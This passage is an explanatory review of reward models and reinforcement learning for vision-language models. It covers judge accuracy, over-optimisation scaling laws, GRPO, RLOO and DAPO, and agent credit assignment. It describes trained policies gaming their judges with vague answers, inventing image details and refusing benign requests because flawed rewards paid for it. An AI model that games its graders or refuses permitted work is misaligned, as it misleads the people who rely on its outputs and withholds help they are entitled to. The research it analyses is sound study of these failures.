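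### Training the grader by reinforcement learning

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based reward to train R1-Reward, a learned reward model, by turning grading into a task with a checkable answer. The model reads a question and two responses, reasons about them and writes "1" or "2". It earns a reward if its choice matches the recorded preference.

The researchers first had GPT-4o write examples of reasoning for 200,000 pairs and used these examples for supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they kept only the harder pairs, where GPT-4o needed at least two attempts to agree with the recorded preference or failed three times.

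Their first runs used Reinforce++, an algorithm that normalises advantages over a whole batch instead of one prompt's rollouts. Training collapsed at around step 150, and the model wrote garbled text up to the maximum length. The researchers identified two numerical causes:

- **Nearly unanimous batches.** The task has only two possible answers, so the model soon gets most of them right. In a batch with 255 correct verdicts and one wrong one, normalisation gives the wrong one an advantage of about −16. The remedy was to discard any advantage beyond 3 in either direction.
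- **Unlimited penalties.** The algorithm multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Clipping limits this ratio when the advantage is positive, but not when a token with a negative advantage has become much more likely. If the logarithm of the probability rises from −10 to −0.1, the ratio is nearly 20,000. The remedy was to cap it at 1,000.

Without the first remedy, accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 71.9% to 69.0%, and without the second it fell to 67.4%. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 64.8%.

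The reward had a fault too. The model sometimes argued that response 2 was better and then wrote "1". If "1" was correct, the reward reinforced the contradiction. The researchers used the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they had started from, to check whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and changed the reward to:

R = correct × (1 + 0.5 × consistent) + 0.5 × format

A correct verdict in the right format now earns a reward of 2 if it follows from the reasoning and 1.5 if it doesn't. A wrong verdict earns 0.5 either way, so the model gains nothing from being consistent when its verdict is wrong. Like other consistency checks, this one doesn't prevent the model from misreading the image.

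Taking the majority of 15 verdicts raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench to 76.5%. The paper reports that at least one of 15 verdicts was correct for nearly every pair, and presents this as a sign that the model could eventually classify them all. But with two possible answers, 15 random guesses would include the correct one more than 99.99% of the time.

*R1-Reward* and *BaseReward* share a lead author but report conflicting results for scoring heads. With the same pairs and the same VLM, a scoring head reached about 56% on VL-RewardBench in *R1-Reward*, where it was the weakest trained design, and about 76% in *BaseReward*, where it was the strongest on that benchmark. Neither paper explains this 20-point gap, which is larger than most of the differences between designs, so the evidence does not establish which design is best.

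### How accurate are judges?

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, tested general models as judges on 4,000 pairs of responses. Three of the four tasks involve producing images. In the fourth, reasoning, models answer questions about images, sometimes drawing sketches as they work. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched the human preference in January 2026:

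| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 |

Human experts agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges because, for the three image tasks, the researchers discarded easy pairs, on which nine models almost all agreed, and pairs on which the human annotators disagreed. Judges would probably do better on ordinary pairs, and people would probably agree less often. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap since January.

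The judges' errors were systematic. If they had been random, an accuracy of 75% would be enough for training, because the better response would still win more often. In the reasoning task, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better response contained an image and the worse one was only text, but only 38.9% of the time when the better response was the text. A policy that could draw would therefore often win by adding a sketch to a worse answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a gap of 17.9 points. Taking a majority of nine verdicts improved the judges by about one point at most, as one would expect if a judge makes the same mistake each time.

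In reinforcement learning, the responses being compared all come from one policy, so accuracy on pairs from the same model is more relevant than accuracy on pairs from different models. For generated images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% on pairs from the same model and 79.7% on pairs from different models. In the reasoning task, the difference was about one percentage point.

Reward models trained on human preferences did not always beat general-purpose models. On reasoning problems with text-only responses, UnifiedReward reached 55.1%, compared with 53.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 69.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 83.8% for GPT-5. Hu and colleagues suggest that many reward models learned from the outputs of older systems and are less reliable on those from newer ones.

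Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-RewardBench*, studied judges that also receive sound, and sorted their mistakes into three types:

- **Perception failure.** The judge misreads the input. One was asked which instrument matched a recording of a drum beat, and it preferred the response that chose a French horn.
- **Modality dominance.** The judge relies on one kind of input and neglects another. Asked whether water could be heard, one looked at the video, saw no splashing and accepted the answer "no", although the recording was full of splashes.
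- **Fusion failure.** The judge perceives each input correctly but combines them badly. One saw a man and a puppy on a beach, heard waves and a woman's voice, and concluded that the sound did not belong to the video. The woman could have been behind the camera.

A judge that grades images alone can make the same mistakes, for example by trusting the wording of a response over the photograph.

The form of the question also affected accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct response in 86.2% of pairs with the responses in one order and 81.5% with the order reversed. When it scored each response separately, its accuracy fell from an average of 83.8% to 71.9%. Part of this drop may be due to ties, which counted as errors. But ties also matter in training, because a group of rollouts with equal scores gives GRPO no training signal.

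### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proves that this distance affects the speed of learning. If the policy's typical responses all receive nearly the same score, the reward has low variance, and both the reward and the true quality rise slowly.

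Suppose a policy produces a good, a middling and a bad description equally often, and two reward models score them:

| | Good | Middling | Bad | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 2 of 3 |

Model A is more accurate, but it scores the good description only 0.01 above the average, while model B scores it 0.63 above. In plain policy-gradient training, model B therefore reinforces the good description about 63 times as strongly, even though it ranks the other two wrongly.

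The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. A reward model that easily distinguishes sense from nonsense gives varied scores to a weak policy's responses, which include both. It may give almost identical scores to a strong policy's responses if they are all sensible, even though some are better than others. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy therefore cannot identify the best one for that policy.

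GRPO removes much of this effect by dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the good description's advantage would be +1.22 with model A and +1.41 with model B. But if model A's scores also varied by 0.02 for no good reason, GRPO would amplify this noise along with the smaller real differences.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model learns from responses that existing models produced before the training run. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses increasingly unlike those it learned from. The score can keep rising while the quality of the responses levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

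Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with text-only models. Paying people to judge responses throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised policies against the smaller models. They treated the large model's score as the true quality.

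They described the results with two curves. The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and R is the gain in true quality:

- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)
- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy does not change; it produces n responses, and the reward model picks one. The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

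For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.79. The gain falls to 1.40 at a KL divergence of 60 and to zero at about 148. The reward model's own score continues to rise, so it cannot be used to find the peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak quality at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not over-optimise faster.

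Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above the mean is then, on average, only 1 above the mean in true quality. Selecting for higher scores therefore improves quality half as much as the scores suggest, but doesn't reduce it. Gao and colleagues conclude that another kind of error must be responsible. One possibility is that a feature such as length correlated with quality in the training pairs but stops correlating with it when training pushes the policy to increase that feature.

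The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. In these experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same true quality, although the reward model scored the penalised ones higher. The penalty can therefore keep a policy from passing the point where true quality peaks, but it doesn't raise that peak, and the developer needs another measure to locate it. The researchers add that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

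Later work found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

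Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Optimising beyond a KL divergence of about log M brings no reliable gain and risks over-optimisation. Because this limit grows only logarithmically with M, adding data raises it slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which increases the achievable gain by only 22%. By the same formula, going from R1-Reward's 200,000 pairs to BaseReward's 2.8 million would increase the achievable gain by about 10%.

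The proof treats the quality of each response as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise from one response to another, so they might need less data. Even so, the formula closely fitted the results when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter one. These experiments used only text, and the number of comparisons doesn't indicate whether they cover the right mistakes. The BaseReward results show that 63,000 pairs can be more useful than 2 million.

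### Rewarding descriptions of things that are not there

A vision-language reward model can also learn to judge responses by their text alone. If the preferred descriptions in its training data are mostly detailed and confident, it can lower its loss by favouring that style, without checking the descriptions against the image. The policy then raises its score by writing detailed, confident descriptions of any image, including invented details. Researchers have called this image-unconditional reward hacking.

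Sun and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking in LLaVA-RLHF by giving the reward model facts about the image, such as a caption, along with the response. They call this method factually augmented RLHF. If the caption mentions two bicycles and a bakery, the reward model can mark down a response that describes five bicycles, even if it interprets the photograph poorly. The caption helps only with what it covers. If the policy invents a red umbrella and the caption doesn't mention umbrellas, the reward model has to rely on the image alone.

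A learned reward model may perceive images no better than the policy it scores. The Skywork team, for instance, froze the VLM's image encoder and trained only the rest of the model, to preserve its existing visual abilities. A reward model built this way can learn to make more use of the encoder's output, but the encoder does not get better at detecting details such as a half-hidden bicycle.

### Answers that fooled the judge

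A reference answer gives a judge a more definite standard, but the judge can still apply it too loosely. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on two VLMs, describes early experiments in which policies fooled judge models after more than 500 training iterations. The policy answered "a correct number between 0 and 10" when asked to count objects, and "a velocity very close to the speed of light" when asked for a speed in a relativity problem.

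Neither answer is false. If the reference answer is 7, then 7 is a correct number between 0 and 10, so a judge that checks for contradictions will find none. The same sentence would also fit nearly every counting problem. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a wrong answer shared across questions in this way was much harder to train away than wrong answers that differed from question to question.

The developers responded by making the policy mark its final answer, so that the checker compares only that part with the reference. They also used programs to check answers when a program could compare them with the reference. A number matcher, for example, would reject "a correct number between 0 and 10". These fixes work only when a question has a definite answer, so they don't help with a request to describe the street.

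The same report concludes that one weak checker can derail the whole training. In one run, the checker for science and mathematics was well tuned, but those for general questions about single and multiple images were not. The policy learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the checker for multiple images. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped rising, and scores on benchmarks such as MathVista dropped sharply. Because the run had two weak checkers, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

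### Flaws that every reward model misses

Averaging the scores of several reward models might prevent a response from exploiting a flaw in one of them, provided the models make different mistakes. In *BaseReward*, averaging two models improved accuracy on fixed pairs of responses, from 81.0 for the better model to 82.6 on the multimodal benchmarks. Weighting the models by their accuracy worked no better than a plain average.

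In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. Training with a reward that predicts which images people find attractive led to oversaturated pictures. Training with a reward that uses an object detector to check for the requested objects led to simple scenes centred on those objects. With every reward, the model also produced distorted objects, extra limbs and merged bodies. Combining the two rewards made training more stable but did not remove these flaws.

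The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with such flaws and one without. They tested eight existing reward models on these pairs, counting a tie as half right. The best, ImageReward, reached 68% accuracy, and three scored 51% or less. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs because it still detects a tennis racket, for example, when the frame is bent. Averaging reward models doesn't help with flaws that all of them miss.

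Hong and colleagues built an additional reward by using about 200 labelled images to search automatically for a prompt that made a VLM good at spotting flaws. This reward chose correctly in 80% of the pairs. Adding it to the reward for attractive images raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetics score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

This is a small version of a more general remedy, which is to keep collecting judgements on the policy's current responses and update the reward model with them. New judgements can cover the responses that the old data lacked. However, each round costs money, and its data starts to become outdated as soon as training resumes, because the policy moves on to responses that the round did not include. Annotators can also correct only the flaws they notice, and a plausible invented detail in a long description is harder to notice than an extra arm.

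## Do more detailed rewards, larger models or other algorithms reduce reward hacking?

Researchers who were mainly trying to build better models came across surplus boxes and answers such as "a correct number between 0 and 10". Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking directly in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote deliberately flawed rewards, then varied the reward, the size of the VLM and the training algorithm. More informative rewards and larger models reduced hacking but never eliminated it.

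### Answering or refusing

In the main task, the policy receives an image with a request and should answer if the request is benign or refuse if it is risky. The items came from existing safety benchmarks. A large language model labelled them and wrote a reference response for each, either a helpful answer or a short refusal. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2,400 examples, then GRPO on 649 items.

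Yao and colleagues compared three rewards:

- **R1** uses only the risk label and whether the response contains a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot" or "unable to".
- **R2** adds up to 3 points for the share of the reference response's words that the policy's response contains.
- **R3** adds a check on visual evidence to R2.

All three also deduct 0.01 per word and include small terms against repetition and very short responses.

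R1 never checks whether an answer is right, although the researchers call it "outcome-only". On a benign image, any response without a refusal phrase earns the same 1.5 points before the small terms are added. The partial answer "I am unable to read the smaller sign, but the large one says 'Bakery'" counts as a refusal.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, graded the trained policies' responses. The hacking rate is the share of responses it classified as hacking, which includes needless refusals and generic answers but not correct refusals. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among responses that receive more training reward than the fine-tuned model's response to the same item. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacks, and 50 of the 100 receive more reward than the fine-tuned model's responses. If 25 of those 50 are hacks, the hacking rate is 40% and the newly rewarded failure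 rate is 50%.

The newly rewarded failure rate was above the hacking rate with both R1 and R2, at both 2 and 32 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures, but their measure does not check whether the earlier response was already a hack. For example, if a policy shortens a needless refusal from 30 words to 10, the reward rises by 0.2 and the old failure counts as newly rewarded. The "worse rate" is more informative because it compares the two models' responses directly. The judge also scored both responses from 0 to 10, and the worse rate is the share of items on which the score fell.

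### When refusing pays

R1 gives these scores for the decision to answer or refuse:

| | Risky image | Benign image |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Answer | −3.0 | +1.5 |

The calculations that follow use the published scores but do not appear in the paper. If an image has probability p of being risky, the expected scores are:

- Refuse: 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5
- Answer: −3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 4.5p

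Refusing therefore gives a higher expected reward than answering whenever p exceeds one third. Of the 649 training items, 234 (36%) are risky, so a model with no access to the input does best by always refusing, which averages +0.12, compared with −0.12 for always answering. With the length penalty, the threshold drops to about 0.23 if a refusal takes 10 words and an answer takes 100.

A policy that can always tell risky from benign images averages 2.04 under R1, so R1 strongly rewards telling them apart. None of the trained policies settled on refusing everything. Refusing everything would have been wrong on 239 of the 320 test items (75%), whereas the highest hacking rate on this test was 42.6%.

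GRPO also weakens the incentive to refuse, because it removes the scale of the rewards. When half of a group refuses, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores are ±3 or ±1.5. Leaving length aside, GRPO would push a policy that ignores its input towards refusing only if more than half the items favoured refusal. The uneven scores therefore probably explain less of the reward hacking than they appear to. The length penalty may explain some of the hacking, because when all eight responses answer a benign question, R1 usually distinguishes them only by length. GRPO then reinforces the shortest response, even if it contains little.

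Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, showed this cancellation while training a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to refuse harmful requests. The training software raised the weight of a penalty while harmful responses remained too common. With ordinary GRPO, the weight rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet 10.2% of test responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% without the penalty. When Han normalised the reward and the penalty separately before applying the weight, the share fell to 4.8%.

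R2 changes the scores for the decision to +2.0 and −2.5 on risky images and −1.5 and +1.0 on benign ones, and halves their weight. By the same calculation, the threshold moves only from 0.33 to about 0.36, almost exactly the share of risky items. The word-overlap term therefore probably accounts for most of R2's effect. It equals three times the square root of the overlap, so on a benign image an answer with a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5, while a refusal with 4% of them earns 0.6. It also scores a full answer higher than an empty one. Raising the overlap from 25% to 36% adds 0.3, enough to offset the length penalty for 30 more words.

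### Less hacking, but many worse answers

These are the hacking rates on the test set without ambiguous items, in percent:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: label and refusal | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| R2: adds word overlap | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| R3: adds keyword evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

With 320 test items, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points. Under R1, the rate drops by much more than that between the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, but the further drop at 32 billion is only two or three responses.

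Training could make responses worse even when the hacking rate was low. Under R1, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning, and the average score fell by 0.64. Even if all the hacks were among these worse responses, more than a third of all responses got worse without being counted as hacks. Shorter, less helpful answers could explain this.

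With R2, the average score rose at every model size, but by at most 0.48, and by only 0.01 at 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion, 26.4% of responses were still worse. R2 seems to have prevented damage more than it improved the policy.

Yao and colleagues then added ambiguous items to the training and test sets. Under R1, hacking rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in the smallest model and from 33.2% to 39.3% in the second smallest. R1 gives a reward of 2.0 for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, even though the reference response is an answer with a short safety note. In this version, 505 of the 906 training items favour refusal, so even GRPO's equal weighting pushes a policy that ignores its input towards refusing.

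The researchers blame the reward's design rather than the difficulty of the items, but their results do not separate the two. R2 gives a higher reward for answering an ambiguous request than for refusing it, yet hacking in the smallest model rose by almost as much, from 25.5% to 30.6%. The extra test items may be harder for the policy or for the judge to grade.

The failure was milder on a second task, answering questions about charts. Training the 2-billion-parameter model with a reward for format alone raised the reward to 4.7 times its starting value and accuracy to 1.1 times, but the judge's scores for the responses fell.

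### Does checking visual evidence help?

R3 should discourage invented details, but its keyword check is easy to exploit. A VLM first lists the things visible in each image, 19 on average. The reward then gives credit for mentioning them and deducts points based on the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference response.

Suppose the list has 20 words, and a response has 20 content words, of which five are on the list and five are in neither source. Adding the other 15 listed words to the response raises the evidence credit from 0.38 to 0.75. It also lowers the deduction for unsupported words from 0.40 to 0.23, because the same five words make up a smaller share of the response. After the length penalty, this systematic error still raises the policy's reward by about 0.4, although the policy has not corrected any of its unsupported claims.

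R3 led to more hacking than R2 at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. In the smallest model, the increase from 25.5% to 27.7% is only about seven responses, so it could be due to chance. The agreement across sizes is better evidence that R3 increases hacking, although every model answered the same 320 items.

On the chart task, the researchers replaced the keyword check with a judge model that checked whether the image supported the response. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the verifier's reliability determines whether visual evidence helps, and they recommend either a judge model or a gate based on perceptual checklists, like PEARL's.

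Their comparison cannot establish this, because the task changed along with the verifier. Keyword checks might have worked better on charts, where the evidence is often printed labels and numbers, and the judge might have failed on the safety images. On charts, the same model was also both the training judge and the final evaluator, so the policy may have learned to score well with that model in particular. Running both verifiers on both tasks, with a different evaluator, would settle the question.

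Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide a cleaner test, though only with text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, using a detailed list of criteria for each question. Runs on the same subject differed only in the verifier, the model that checked answers against the criteria. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and measured how many were unanimously rejected by three stronger judges.

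| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger verifier kept improving. This comparison supports the view that the verifier's reliability matters, and it doesn't involve a change of task.

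Even with the stronger verifier, training on detailed criteria made answers to medical questions more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model in 85.8% of cases, but judges without them preferred the original model in 78.4%. About 90% of the total weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this encouraged the policy to add material, though they did not test it by changing the weights. R3's list of visible things creates a similar incentive.

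Giving the judge the image does not guarantee a better verdict either. In Han's experiment, a human annotator who saw the images agreed more closely with a text-only judge than with one that also saw them (0.85 against 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the judges were different models, and harmful advice is usually recognisable from the text alone. A judge would need to see a photograph to recognise a made-up detail in its description.

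### Do larger models hack less?

In older experiments, by contrast, more capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found this in four environments with faulty rewards that they built for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply.

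Results with language models are mixed:

- Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy gained less from optimising against a learned reward, but the gap between the learned score and true quality was almost the same as for a smaller policy.
- Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weaker verifier on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of wrongly credited criteria again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.
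- In Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, policies wrote stories for a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict. Quality, as scored by a separate 32-billion-parameter model, peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for one half that size. The larger policy still reached the higher peak.
- *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents on tests they could see and tests they could not. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but even the strongest had some gap.

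The incentives in each reward may explain much of this disagreement. Under R1, correctly separating risky from benign images receives a far higher reward than refusing everything, so a model that recognises more of the images has less incentive to refuse needlessly. When an exploit receives a higher reward than the intended behaviour, greater ability does not discourage the exploit and may help the policy find it sooner. If this explanation is right, Yao and colleagues' results show that size helps when failures come from uncertainty about the image, but not that larger models are generally less prone to reward hacking.

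### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using a more extreme reward that ignored both the image and the risk label. It gave 5 points for the exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Responses over 15 words lost 0.5 points for every five extra words.

They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO and two alternatives. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. It also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss, according to *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* in the documentation for Swift, the training framework the researchers used.

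DAPO is a set of changes to GRPO. According to Swift's *DAPO*, the method raises the upper clipping limit so that the probability of unlikely tokens can increase faster, and skips groups whose rewards are all equal. It also weights every token equally across responses, whereas GRPO gives each response the same total weight regardless of length.

GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at all three model sizes, and RLOO's was between 67% and 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion, where it was the lowest of the three algorithms. The researchers nevertheless recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, because it did comparatively well at every size. GRPO and RLOO did not clearly improve with size, which fits the incentive explanation because this reward gives no credit for recognising the image, but that explanation does not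 account for DAPO's improvement.

Yao and colleagues propose that GRPO's normalisation dilutes the extreme reward, while RLOO passes it on in full. The arithmetic supports this. If one of eight short responses contains the exact phrase and the other seven earn −1, the response with the phrase has an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. But if the designer divided every reward by ten, the RLOO advantage would fall to 0.6 while the GRPO advantage would stay the same. Common optimisers also rescale updates, so the difference in training is probably smaller than the gap between 2.65 and 6.

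The researchers attribute DAPO's result to its separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they think protect larger models because those models can keep their responses varied. However, they list DAPO's loss with a single clipping range of 0.2. In Swift, that loss setting turns on only the equal weighting of tokens, and the higher clipping limit is a separate option, so the feature they credit may have been switched off.

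A more basic problem with the test is that the algorithm that learns most slowly looks the most robust, because the policy can learn nothing useful from this reward. In the smallest model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, but the same slowness would be a disadvantage with a good reward. Comparing the policies at equal reward would show whether GRPO resists hacking or only takes longer to start hacking.

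Other experiments with language models give no consistent ranking of the algorithms. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that training with GRPO and a weak KL penalty led to minimal answers, sometimes with no reasoning, and that DAPO's token weighting reduced the problem. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a model on a task with a loophole, and a score designed to detect hacking rose sharply under both RLOO and GRPO. GRPO did not prevent reward hacking in Moya and colleagues' hint-copying task either. When they started from a second mixture of training examples, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

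### One model family, one judge

No published study appears to have replicated Yao and colleagues' experiment, which tested only Qwen3-VL models, and other models might behave quite differently. In the text-only study *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight language models learned to exploit a faulty reward during reinforcement learning. The other six did so after fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, only 1.2% of which showed the exploit. Earlier training data could therefore matter as much as model size.

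The evaluator is also a Qwen model, and its prompt for comparing two responses identified which came from the fine-tuned model and which from the model after reinforcement learning. These labels may have biased its scores towards either model. Hiding the labels and randomising the order would remove this risk, and people could check a sample, as Han's annotator did with 200 responses.

Finally, the rewards were deliberately faulty, so the hacking rates do not indicate how common hacking is in ordinary training. Han's reward for benign requests gave 65% of its weight to a useful answer and the rest to not refusing. Models trained with ordinary GRPO on this reward needlessly refused only 1.3% of benign test requests, averaged over three runs. Over-refusal can also arise without a reward like R1. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) trained a VLM to locate described objects or report that they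 were absent. With GRPO, the model became more accurate on absent objects than on present ones and lost some of its ability to locate objects. Supervised fine-tuning caused the same drift, so the reward was not the only possible cause.

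## What changes when the model acts over many steps?

An agent that operates a computer reads a screenshot, clicks or types, gets a new screenshot and continues, perhaps for twenty actions. Suppose a user asks it to total a spreadsheet column and save the file as a PDF. In one run, the agent performs nineteen actions correctly and then saves to the wrong folder. In another, it opens three irrelevant menus, recovers and succeeds. If the reward depends only on the result, GRPO makes all twenty actions in the failed run less likely and makes opening the irrelevant menus more likely. Working out which actions contributed to the success or failure is called credit assignment.

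Long tasks also make success rare. An agent that gets each action right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes 36% of twenty-action tasks. At 80% per action, it completes about 1%. At that success rate, 91% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success and provide no learning signal for GRPO.

PPO's additional network can help by predicting the final reward after each action. If the predicted chance of success drops from 0.7 to 0.2 when the agent opens the wrong folder, that click gets an advantage of about −0.5. But the network has to learn its predictions from the same rare successes.

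Designers can also score each step. One method compares each action with a recorded demonstration, for example by checking whether a click lands in the box that a person clicked. This gives feedback at every step but penalises a keyboard shortcut that works just as well. Once the agent departs from the demonstration, the next recorded action may also not apply to the screen it sees. Showing the agent the demonstration's screenshots avoids this, but the agent never practises recovering from its mistakes. Another method uses a model to score progress, which needs no demonstration but gives the agent many more chances to exploit the scoring model's errors.

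### Thought collapse

In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to play a card game. The model sees four playing cards and must build a formula that equals 24, adding one number or operator at a time. Solutions can take more than ten steps. A correct formula earns a reward of 10, while an illegal action or an incorrect formula earns −1. The model writes a short "thought" before each action, but the reward does not depend on it.

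During training, the model's thoughts became repetitive and stopped depending on the cards. In quite different situations, saved versions of the model kept writing that they should append "10" to the formula, and then did so. The researchers call this thought collapse. A 13-billion-parameter model showed the same trend, and doubling the training to 30,000 steps did not help.

The choice of 10 may reflect how often that value appears. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so more than three quarters of randomly dealt hands contain a card worth 10, which makes it the best guess for a model that ignores the cards.

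To prevent the collapse, the researchers used GPT-4o as a corrector. At each step, it checks the policy's thought for misread cards and faulty reasoning, and rewrites the thought if it finds either. It can also run a program that finds formulas equal to 24. The policy learns to copy the corrected thoughts by supervised fine-tuning, while PPO trains its actions on the game's reward.

| Model | Games won (%) |
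|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 |
| Trained on the game's reward only | 2.5 |
| Trained to copy corrected thoughts only | 11.0 |
| Trained on both (GTR) | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o with the program | 13.5 |

Copying thoughts without any reward therefore achieves more than half of GTR's improvement over the game's reward alone. GTR also ends games early once they become unwinnable, which complicates the comparison with the second row. The run that only copied thoughts also ended games early, so the rise from 11.0% to 17.5% is better evidence that the reward helps once something else keeps the reasoning on track.

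In ALFWorld, a simulated home where the agent does chores such as cooling an apple in the fridge, GTR's best success rate during training was 17%, compared with 4% for outcome rewards alone.

Replacing the corrections with a VLM judge's numerical scores raised the reward somewhat but not the number of games won. A model can learn from a corrected thought that it mistook a king for a 3, but it can't learn this from a low score. Copying the corrector's actions as well as its thoughts also worked poorly, because GPT-4o sometimes approved actions that contradicted the thoughts. Matching each step to a reference can fail in the same way if the reference contains mistakes.

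Outcome rewards do not always cause thought collapse. In simpler card games that usually take no more than five steps, they raised success from 59.5% to 90.5% in one and from 25.5% to 40.1% in another. These games also have fewer cards and fewer possible actions, so their short length may not be the only reason thought collapse did not occur.

### Rewarding descriptions and predictions

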